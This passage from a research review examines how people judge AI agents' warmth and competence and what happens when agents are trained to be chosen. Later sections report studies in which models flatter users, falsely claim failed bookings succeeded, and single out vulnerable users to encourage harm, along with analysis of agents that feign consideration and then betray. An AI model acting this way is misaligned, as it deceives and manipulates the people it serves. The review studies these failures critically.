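This result addresses a weakness of the Coins studies, where the agents differed much more in perceived warmth than in perceived competence. In the trust game, the descriptions changed competence ratings by 2.6 points on a seven-point scale and warmth ratings by 1.9, yet warmth had the larger effect. However, it isn't obvious what skill in this game would mean, since the second player only decides how much to return. The words "partner" and "opponent" also nearly reveal whether participants will get their money back.

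A puzzle experiment supports another suggestion from the Coins studies, that people may mistake selfishness for skill. In *Can't Do or Won't Do?*, Kulms, Mattar and Kopp (2016) had 77 people fit blocks together with an agent. The participant recommended one of two blocks, and the agent could accept the recommendation or take the other block. One block was harder to place, but whoever placed it earned twice as many points. Both players earned a bonus for completed rows.

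Kulms and colleagues found that an agent that placed its blocks badly seemed more competent if it ignored recommendations and always took the valuable block. People rated it nearly as competent as the agents that played well, although it did much worse, apparently because they thought it was pursuing its own goals successfully. Ratings of cooperativeness correlated strongly with trustworthiness but only moderately with competence. The study was exploratory and had only about 19 people per group, but the competence ratings are what one would expect if the Coins participants partly mistook grabbing coins for ability.

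### Robots as teammates

Experiments with physical robots show that people don't always prefer the robot they see as warmer. In *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams* (Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2019), each participant played a five-round game in a team with two robots. In each round, every player contributed either to the team's goal or to their own. One robot always contributed to the team and the other never did.

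People rated the prosocial robot's social qualities more highly whether the team won or lost. But Correia and colleagues found significant differences in how people rated the robots' competence, and in which robot they preferred as a future partner, only when the team lost. Perhaps the selfish robot's behaviour seemed harmless when the team won anyway. In Coins, by contrast, every coin that a selfish agent took from a participant was a visible loss.

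A card game gave similar results. Two people and two robots formed two teams, so partners shared a goal but competed against the other pair. One robot, Emys, was competitive, while the other, Glin, focused more on its relationship with its partner. Correia, Petisca and colleagues (2018) report in *"I Choose... YOU!"* that once people had partnered with the robots, there was no longer a clear favourite. People tended to prefer the robot from the winning team. More competitive people also tended to prefer Emys, and less competitive people Glin, which suggests that a competitive partner can be attractive if it is competing on one's own side.

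In *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* (2019), participants played cooperatively with cooperative robots and selfishly with selfish ones, much as people usually treat each other. In the American experiments, by contrast, many people exploited a cooperative AI.

People can accept a robot that isn't pleasant. *Walk the Talk!* (Correia, Chandra and colleagues, 2019) varied whether a robot's words matched its actions in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. The robot could criticise people without damaging their impression of it, as long as its actions matched its words.

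### When competence counts

Either warmth or competence could matter more when an AI joins a team. Research on technology suggests that people adopt tools they find useful, while research on human colleagues suggests that people prefer likeable ones. *Social perception in Human-AI teams* (Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues, 2023) tested both qualities in two studies. In the first, people watched videos and imagined adding one of eight AI teammates to a team they knew. In the second, teams in a laboratory worked with a supposed AI that a person was secretly operating.

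Both warmth and competence affected how receptive people were to the AI. Competence was particularly important for whether they used the AI's knowledge and accepted it as a teammate. Teams that accepted the AI also thought their long-term prospects were better. The importance of competence fits the swarm study, in which people preferred groups of robots that seemed more competent, and the puzzle task with human partners, where a partner's ability could only help.

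The table compares the effects of warmth and competence in five experiments. The units differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row can be compared with each other.

| Experiment | Could the other player gain at the person's expense? | Effect of warmth | Effect of competence | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, Study 2 | Yes | Odds ratio 5.56 | Odds ratio 0.80 | Said which agent they preferred |
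| Coins, Study 3 | Yes | Odds ratio 2.27 | Not significant | Chose whether to play again, for money |
| Token game, first round (McKee and colleagues) | Yes | Odds ratio 1.16 | Not significant | Gave money to an assigned agent |
| Trust game (Samson and Zaleśkiewicz) | Yes | 2.15 more tokens | 0.67 more tokens | Entrusted money to a human or AI |
| Robot swarm videos | No | Coefficient 0.74 | Coefficient 0.92 | Said how much they wanted the group as a teammate |

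In Coins, an agent's skill helped people only if the agent used it on their behalf, which also explains much of this pattern. Suppose a machine has ability *k*, and *a* measures how far it uses that ability for the person, from −1 (entirely against them) to 1 (entirely for them). The machine is then worth about *a × k* to the person.

This formula implies that warmth should matter more in more able machines. Changing *a* from −1 to 1 adds 2 to the value of a machine with an ability of 1, but 6 to the value of one with an ability of 3. In the trust game, warmth had about the same effect for skilled and unskilled players, which doesn't fit the formula. But the game was a poor test if the second player had no use for skill. The Coins results fit better, because people preferred the less skilled agent only in the selfish pair.

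Competence made people less likely to prefer a machine only in Coins, and only in the first two studies. Elsewhere it helped a little or made no clear difference, even when interests conflicted. The negative effect probably depends on people seeing a more able opponent take more from them. The swarm study also shows that warmth can matter when everyone has the same goal, since the robots that seemed warmer shared useful information for longer.

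No experiment has varied the conflict of interest while using the same machines and measure of preference, so other differences between the studies could contribute to the pattern. The studies in which competence mattered most asked people to watch videos, imagine a teammate or rate one. When people had money at stake, they were usually deciding how much to give a partner. Sending nothing in the trust game amounts to refusing to deal with the other player, but only Study 3 of Coins let people decide whether to keep playing with an agent they had just met.

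Most of the games also lasted minutes or a few hours, which may be too short to show what people want from a machine they use every day. *Beyond responsiveness*, a 2026 paper on AI learning devices, cites a study in which warmth became more important to users over time and competence less so. If that holds for game partners, short experiments understate how much people come to care about warmth.

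## How do people choose between a human and an AI partner?

In Coins, the alternative to playing with an agent was another agent or nobody, but elsewhere it is often a person. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 975 participants, in which people and chatbots competed to be chosen as partners. At first, people avoided candidates labelled as bots, although they did not expect less from them. Within ten rounds they were choosing the bots more often than the humans, because the bots gave more and the labels let people learn that they did.

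### Ten points and two candidates

One player, the selector, starts each round with 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector can ask them a question, and both reply. The selector then either keeps the points or entrusts them to one candidate, which triples them to 30. Each candidate decides how many of the 30 to return if chosen, without knowing what the selector will do. Afterwards, all three players see one another's decisions.

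An even split gives each side 15 points, and the selector gains if the candidate returns more than 10. Candidates don't have to return anything. They are identified only as A and B, and the same three players never meet twice, so a selector cannot learn how a particular candidate behaves.

Each group had five selectors and ten candidates, who kept their roles throughout. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers gave each bot a name, a personality and the rules, but no strategy. The bots had no information about earlier rounds, so they could not learn from them. Participants earned a bonus of up to £9, based on three randomly selected rounds.

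### Credit for the wrong candidates

In Study 1, nobody knew that some groups contained bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, and the humans in the same groups returned 11.4. Selectors therefore nearly doubled their points by entrusting them to a bot, but gained little by entrusting them to a human. Yet when selectors entrusted their points to someone, they chose a human 53 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split.

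The bots were fairly easy to spot by the length of their messages, which averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for humans. A selector who always picked the longer message would have earned more than the real selectors did. General suspicion was not much help, since 83 per cent of participants in mixed groups thought that at least one player was a bot, but so did 55 per cent in groups that had none.

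Selectors also guessed how many points each candidate would return. They expected 13.7 from the bots and 12.8 from the humans, so they underestimated the bots by more than 5 points. In a shorter account of the first two studies, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, show how the error about humans grew:

| Human candidates in mixed groups | Selectors expected | Humans returned |
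|---|---|---|
| First round | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| Last round | 13.7 | 9.7 |

The researchers attribute the change in the error to selectors crediting humans with the bots' generosity. That explains the rise in expectations, but more than half of the change came from humans returning less. Selectors did not notice this decline, whereas in groups without bots their guesses stayed close to what candidates returned.

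To test the explanation, the researchers fitted a standard learning model, in which a belief moves part of the way towards each new outcome:

new belief = old belief + α × (points returned − old belief).

The learning rate α sets how far a selector's expectation moves after each return. Suppose a selector expects 13 points from anyone, α is 0.3, and a bot returns 19. The expectation then rises to 14.8. If the selector knows the candidate was a bot, only the expectation about bots should rise. Without labels, a better-than-expected return from a bot also raises expectations of humans somewhat, and a worse-than-expected return from a human lowers expectations of bots. A version of the model with separate beliefs about humans and bots predicted selectors' guesses better than a version with one shared belief, but only when candidates had labels.

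### What the labels changed

In Study 2, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots. Half of the groups also saw an icon marking each candidate as human or bot. Study 3 repeated this design with 18 rounds instead of 10. The table gives the chance that a candidate of each type was chosen in a round. The two figures add up to less than 100 per cent because selectors could keep their points.

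| Rounds | Labels? | Human chosen | Bot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, first two rounds | Yes | 53% | 36% |
| Study 2, second half | Yes | 39% | 54% |
| Study 3, second half | No | 41% | 50% |

These figures understate selectors' preferences because some pairs offered no choice between a human and a bot. If pairs formed at random, only five in nine contained one of each. Assuming also that selectors were equally willing to invest whichever pair they met, the Study 2 rates imply that those who faced a mixed pair chose the human about two-thirds of the time at first and the bot a little under two-thirds of the time later.

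Selectors were reluctant to choose labelled bots early on, even though in the first two rounds they expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans. If anything, they were giving up a little money to have a human partner. By the last round they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans, so choosing a human meant giving up more. They had also learned that the bots returned what they promised and that humans tended to return less.

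Each half of this reversal was only just statistically significant in Study 2, which had 15 groups in each condition. But Study 3 found the same reversal with new participants, so it is probably not a fluke.

The paper's summary that people did not favour hidden bots holds for ten rounds, but in the second half of Study 3's longer game, selectors chose hidden bots more often than humans, as they did with labelled bots. With labels, selectors moved from humans to bots, whereas without labels they moved from humans to keeping their points, and trust in the group as a whole fell despite the hidden bots' generosity. Selectors with the least accurate expectations withdrew most.

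### Why the human candidates did not compete

Theories of biological markets predict that candidates who lose partners to more generous rivals will offer more. The human candidates in Study 2 instead returned less in later rounds, which kept their earnings steady although selectors chose them less often. In the longer game, returning less did not prevent their earnings from falling in the second half. They did write longer messages for a while, but shortened them again towards the end.

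The labels gave humans a shared reputation, which created a social dilemma among them. A human who returned 19 points instead of 12 would give up 7 points every time, while any improvement in what selectors expected would benefit all five human candidates. Honest candidates gained little by making promises, because selectors had learned to discount promises from humans. In Study 2, humans were chosen more often in groups where they returned more, but no individual could bring this about alone.

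Humans would not have profited from copying the bots, because they earned more per round despite being chosen less often. In the second half of Study 2, a bot had a 54 per cent chance of being chosen and kept about 11 of the 30 points, for an average of about 6 points per round. A human had a 39 per cent chance and kept about 18, for an average of about 7. These estimates use average returns over the whole game. Humans returned less later on, so their real lead was probably larger.

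### From chatbots back to trained agents

In Coins, each agent kept its colour, so participants in the first two studies could connect good treatment with the agent responsible. When Jiang and colleagues removed that connection, considerate behaviour lost most of its advantage. When they labelled types but not individuals, people formed an opinion of the whole type. A considerate agent might then gain or lose partners because of how other machines with the same label behave.

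The experiments also gave people rival partners and put money at stake, both of which were missing from at least some of the Coins studies. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure perceived warmth. Wanting more points would explain the selectors' later choices, so those choices do not show that anyone had come to like the bots.

The findings that carry over to reinforcement learning agents are mainly those on how people learn about a partner whose behaviour stays the same, since the Coins agents were also fixed by the time people met them. The bots' generosity may not carry over, because it came from a language model's general training rather than from rewards in this game. Given the same instructions, other language models also wrote longer messages than people, and all but one small model returned more than people did.

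An agent trained on its own points would have little reason to behave like this. If bots had returned 12 points, as humans did, and selectors had chosen both types equally, each bot would have earned about 8 points per round instead of 6. Adding concern for the selector through SVO does not reproduce the bots' behaviour either. With the reward formula used for the Coins agents, a chosen candidate that returns *R* points receives

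(30 − R) · cos θ + R · sin θ.

Below 45° this is highest when the agent returns nothing, and above 45° when it returns everything. At exactly 45°, the angle used for the prosocial Coins agents, every division has the same value. An agent could therefore be reliably considerate in Coins and still have no learned preference for how much to return in this game, unless its training also rewarded it for being chosen again.

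### A penalty that lasted fifty rounds

An earlier experiment with a learning agent found no such recovery. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma for at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. The bot used S++, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adapts within a few rounds. The researchers told about half the participants the truth about whether their partner was human and misled the rest, which separates the effect of what participants were told from the effect of the partner's behaviour.

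People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans, because cooperation between humans declined over the game while the bots kept it steady. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, enough to cancel the bots' advantage. This effect was not significant in the first round. It appeared in the second, when people were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot whatever it had just done, and lasted for the rest of the game. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

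The bots' learning may have helped the gap persist. S++ has an aspiration level, the payoff it expects, which starts at the payoff from mutual cooperation and falls when partners defect. The lower it falls, the less likely the algorithm is to try to establish cooperation. People defected more against bots they knew to be bots, so those bots' aspiration levels fell further. GPT-4o, which had no record of past rounds, kept returning 19 points no matter how often selectors had passed it over.

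The two experiments also differ in what people had to learn. Selectors saw humans and bots side by side, and the bots returned about 7 points more than the humans. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma saw only one partner, which was only moderately better than a person. In the partner selection game, the candidate moves last, so a selector can profit from a generous bot only by choosing it, whereas a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can also profit by defecting against it.

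In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play Prisoner's Dilemmas with a new partner each round, exchanging messages before they played. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or a language model, which played as a selfish, fair or always cooperative character. They cooperated as much with the fair agents as with other people, but significantly less with the cooperative agents, even though they rated these as more trustworthy and likeable than humans. Those qualities would probably have won the cooperative agents many partners in the game that Jiang and colleagues designed, but in this one people could take advantage of them.

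The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and the paper presents this as one reason they succeeded. The evidence for that is weak, because the three characters differed in their reasoning and messages as well as in how often they broke promises.

### Labels in groups

Two experiments from 2026 show how much it matters whether people can see what each group member does. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three and added a bot, labelled either human or AI, as each group's fourth member. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by half and was then shared equally. Participants saw only the group's total.

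Contributions differed by less than half a token between the two labels, and the analysis could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people responded to the group because they could not tell who had contributed what. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the result less surprising. The bot's strategy also made no significant difference, although some bots gave everything in every round and others gave nothing. People who did not respond clearly to such different strategies were unlikely to respond to a label. They also could not choose or leave a partner.

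*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found that labelling players as AI mattered when people could choose their partners. The researchers analysed the play of 2,234 participants, who bargained in groups of three over 12 points for ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value as time passed. Every player was a person, but some were labelled as AI on the other players' screens. Players could not see their own labels.

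| In groups with both labels | Shown as human | Shown as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Share of rounds included in the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players shown as AI earned about 18 per cent less than those shown as human. About 29 per cent of the gap came from being left out more often and 71 per cent from worse terms. The gap was there even when all three players agreed. It began with the opening offers. When players shown as human faced one opponent of each type, they offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI.

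Measuring only whether people accept a partner would have missed most of this penalty. The Coins experiments have the same limitation, because people may choose an agent again and still take its coins.

The penalty showed no clear change over the ten rounds. In Study 2 of Jiang and colleagues, labelled bots overtook humans in about the same time, but those bots gave selectors a reason to change their minds. The supposed AI players here were ordinary people, with no extra generosity to discover. Players may also have kept accepting low offers, because a player who did not know their own label could not tell why the offers were poor, and holding out cost everyone money. In two-player deals, people kept about the same number of points whether their partner appeared as human or AI, so neither choice was clearly a mistake.

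Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI was acting for a human, expecting this to reduce the penalty. The penalty was £0.15 per round, compared with £0.16 for an independent AI, although the data do not quite rule out a modest effect. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes another study in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner, but not when they were unsure.

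| Experiment | Did the AI behave differently from people? | Could people see individual behaviour? | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Studies 2 and 3 | Yes, it was much more generous | Yes | A penalty, then an advantage |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Somewhat, it kept cooperation steadier | Yes | A lasting penalty |
| Mutzner and colleagues | It followed a fixed strategy under either label | No, only the group total | None detected |
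| Godazgar and colleagues | No, every player was a person | Yes | A lasting penalty |

This evidence suggests that people overcome their reluctance when they can see that the machine is clearly the better partner. But the four experiments used different games and different kinds of AI, so they cannot establish that rule. To test it, researchers would need to use a single game and vary how generous the labelled bots are and whether the bots keep learning.

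A much larger body of work supports the distinction between choosing a machine and treating it well. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies in which people interacted with either a human or an agent that performed equally well. People behaved less generously towards agents, by about 0.65 standard deviations, and liked them somewhat less. But their actions showed about as much trust in agents as in humans, and the six studies that measured whether people wanted to interact with the partner again found no significant difference. When the interaction was competitive, people were more satisfied with an agent than with a human.

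## Would an agent trained to be chosen be warm or only seem so?

An agent that learned from people's choices would probably treat them well as long as they could see how it treated them and could leave. If giving signs of good intentions were easier than treating people well and got the agent chosen just as often, training would tend to produce the signs instead. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on people's choices in a game like Coins, so the evidence comes from theory and from experiments with language models.

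McKee and colleagues suggest that developers could use people's preferences as a training objective, but warn of the risk by citing Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam results, for example, become a worse guide to what pupils know once schools teach to the exam.

The Coins agents were trained with a reward based only on points, not on being chosen. The prosocial agents' warmth was a by-product of that reward, so a participant who noticed it could expect the same treatment in the next game. If training had rewarded being chosen, the agents might have stopped showing restraint as soon as the participant chose them.

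An agent's warmth is performed if it shows signs of good intention because they get it chosen, without giving the person the matching benefit. How likely this is depends on how much reward the agent gives up by showing those signs.

### The price of looking considerate

Suppose a display of good intentions costs a selfish agent *c* points and raises its chance of being chosen by Δp, and being chosen is worth *V* points. The display pays if

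Δp · V > c.

People can rely on the display if selfish agents would lose more than they gain from it but it is still worthwhile for considerate ones. It usually is worthwhile for a considerate agent. At an SVO of 45°, for example, letting a coin's owner collect it is already worth more to the agent than taking it.

Suppose a selfish agent in Coins normally takes six coins per game, each worth 1 point to it. If it takes only three in the first game, it looks considerate but earns 3 fewer points. If the participant chooses it for one more game, it takes six coins and earns 6 points. Restraint in the first game therefore increases the agent's expected total score if it raises the chance of being chosen by more than 3/6, or 50 percentage points.

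The agent gains more from the display when more games follow. If the participant can leave after any game, the agent has to stay restrained until the last one. Being chosen for *n* further games is worth 3(n − 1) + 6 points, so the agent comes out ahead if the display raises its chance of being chosen by more than 1/(n + 1). If the participant has to commit to all the games in advance, the agent can take six coins in each, and the threshold falls to 1/(2n).

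| Further games | Threshold if the participant can leave | Threshold if the participant is committed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 17% | 10% |

If a participant who can leave stays as long as the agent is restrained, commitment makes an initial display of restraint benefit the agent more and help the participant much less. With five games after the first, a participant who can leave is treated well in five of the six, while a committed one is treated well only in the first.

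The third Coins experiment gives a rough idea of how much looking considerate helps. By the earlier estimate, the prosocial agents' extra warmth multiplied the odds of another game by about 2.7, which can raise a probability by at most about 25 percentage points. So the selfish agent in this example would lose by pretending for the sake of one further game. If participants could leave, it would need at least four further games to gain from pretending. But the participants' only alternative was playing alone, and looking considerate might matter more if they could choose a rival agent instead.

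### The last game

The second game in that experiment was known to be the last. An agent that had been considerate only to get chosen would have had no reason to stay considerate, since nothing it did could affect whether it was chosen again. Participants were safe from such a change because the agents had never learned to treat a last game differently.

If people expect betrayal in the last game, they will refuse to play it, and cooperation can then unravel back to the first game, as it would among purely selfish workers in the laboratory labour market. An uncertain end avoids this. Suppose each game is followed by another with probability δ. An agent that takes three coins every game gets 3/(1 − δ) coins on average, while one that takes six now and loses its partner for good gets 6. Taking three each time therefore earns at least as much if δ is at least one half. A selfish agent then treats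 the participant just as well as an agent that is content with three coins would.

A trained agent can betray someone in the last game only if its observations or memory indicate which game it is in. But hiding the number of games would not prevent this if the agent could infer the end from something else, such as a change in how people play.

### Words, gestures and coins

A selfish agent loses nothing by sending a friendly message, and it gains if the message raises its chance of being chosen. A promise becomes informative only if breaking it makes the agent less likely to be chosen later. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, for instance, people who saw which candidates were human learned to give less weight to promises from humans.

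Leaving a coin is a better sign than words because the agent loses the point. It also helps the participant directly, whatever the agent's reason. Still, an agent could look warm in Coins while giving up few points. It could turn away from coins the participant was going to reach first. It could also take the participant's coins early in the game and leave them alone near the end. This could work because the on-screen list covers only about the last 13 seconds and the participant decides soon afterwards. Even without any agent planning to deceive, training would make such moves more common if agents that happened to make them were chosen more often.

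People also judge each other by how they reach a decision. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, let participants check exactly what helping someone would cost before deciding whether to help. More of them helped without checking when others could see whether they had checked. Observers trusted these people more than those who checked before helping, and the people who hadn't checked were in fact more trustworthy.

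Helping without checking how much it will take is a useful signal among people because it is risky for someone who wants to help only when the sacrifice is small. It would not work as well for a trained agent. The agent's network does the same amount of computation whether it takes a coin or leaves it, and a participant cannot see that computation. The closest thing a participant could see is the agent hesitating beside a coin, and training could remove that hesitation without disadvantaging the agent.

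### A chatbot that learned from thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training for the update included a new reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

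The model had done well in most of OpenAI's checks, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to rely on the users' response. A model trained on users' approval is likely to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial was poor evidence that the model was good for users.

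OpenAI changed several things about GPT-4o at once, including how it used its memory of earlier conversations, so the update was not a controlled experiment. The company says only that user feedback probably contributed to the sycophancy. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

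### Finding the users who can be fooled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such feedback in isolation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to earn thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

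In another setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Williams and colleagues made some of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the others proper advice. Average ratings would barely reveal this, so an average warmth rating like those in the Coins studies could also hide an agent that exploited a few inattentive players.

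The researchers tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about its success and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Adding safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy task, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which could have given developers false confidence.

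Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users' weaknesses themselves, so their results show what training can do when such users exist, but not how many real people would reward a chatbot for misleading them.

### Competing for an audience

The experiment closest to partner choice is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities each picked one. The model then trained on the winning message. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

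The table shows the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o, acting as a checker, found false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
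| Social media, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou also found increases in populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in both models. Llama's social media posts were the only exception to the increase in harmful content. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger and more consistent than it was. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation it reports is an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that those figures come from different versions of the training. The version with the larger gain in sales raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent.

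It is also unclear how much the false claims helped the models win. Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often, but they beat the untrained model's pitches in barely more than half of comparisons. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but the checker found misrepresentation in only 2.6 per cent of its pitches. Most of the extra appeal must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Training the same models on randomly picked messages would show how much of the dishonesty came from competition and how much from further training of any kind.

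Competition to be chosen can make people more generous, but El and Zou's setup shows why it need not. The audience saw only the message, and the model could not improve the product, so it could win more often only by writing a more persuasive message. By contrast, the selfish agents that Anastassacos and colleagues trained learned to cooperate because others picked them based on their actual moves.

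### People like to hear that they are right

Simulated audiences may be easier to please than real ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how real people respond to flattery. They first gave 11 leading models posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writers' actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

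The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to endorse their actions or did not. After one conversation, those who used the flattering chatbot felt about 25 per cent more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people trusted the flattering chatbots more, rated their answers higher and were more inclined to use them again.

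Another experiment separated warmth of tone from flattery by having participants read answers in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral one. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the endorsement, so a neutral tone would not protect people from it. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests that one reason for the harm is that the flattering chatbots were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view.

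Knowing about flattery may not protect people either. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them (Stanford University, 2026).

This is good evidence that performed warmth can win people over, but participants only said they would return, which required them to give nothing up. They might also have tired of the flattery over months. Part of the harm fell on the other person in the conflict, whom a user has little reason to consider when choosing a chatbot. In Coins, by contrast, an agent can hurt only the person who decides whether to keep it.

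### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Developers can also train a model to sound warm without rewarding it for being chosen. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in the voice of a close, supportive friend while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The final results are in the journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026).

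The models answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Before warmth training, their error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across tasks. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

To check whether any further training would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before. The two styles may differ in more than warmth, but the comparison suggests that sounding like a friend made the models less likely to contradict people.

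*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the training data at about ten times the size and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm versions of them. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. On the four datasets that Ibrahim and colleagues used, the warm model scored higher than the one trained on the original replies in seven of 12 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

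Their results make it less certain that warmth has a general downside, but they provide little evidence about whether it increases sycophancy. Before any further training, their three models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93 per cent of the time on the test, which left little room for an increase.

Shi and colleagues then used training data that matched the tasks in the tests. They trained one version of each model to be warm throughout and another to vary its tone, for example by being direct about maths and warm with people who needed emotional support. On the three tests of factual knowledge, the warm versions lost at most 3 percentage points.

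This suggests that warmth and accuracy can go together, with two reservations. On a test of counselling answers, the warm versions of two models improved far less than they had with the earlier data, and the third got worse. They may have kept their accuracy partly because they had not become much warmer. The warm versions also did worse on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief:

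| Honesty score (higher is better) | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone varied by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Honesty under pressure is more relevant than general knowledge to whether warmth is performed, and all three models became less honest under pressure when trained to be warm throughout. This comparison had no neutral version, so some of the loss may have come from the data. All three models did better when trained to vary their tone.

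Shi and colleagues also rewarded one small model directly for empathy. It became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. They did only a single run and call the result preliminary, but it is their closest test of training a model for warmth.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to trick into harmful answers, and ask whether this comes from warmth itself or from the way researchers build the data. Their training examples instead pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies, so a model can learn to stay friendly without giving in. Ordinary friendly conversations give it little chance to practise this.

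### From chatbots to players of Coins

The pressure to only seem warm should also apply to game agents, because it does not depend on language. Training that rewards being chosen strengthens whatever behaviour gets an agent chosen, and people choose based on what they notice. In Coins, participants had no running score, so an agent could have gained from harm that they overlooked. A visible score would make such harm harder to overlook.

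The particular failures of language models may not carry over to agents that play Coins. A chatbot starts with human writing to imitate, including flattery, and its user may not find out for weeks that its advice was bad. A Coins agent starts with no social skills, and the person playing with it can see which coins it takes. It would be harder for such an agent to seem warm without giving up something of value, though adding a chat window would make it easier.

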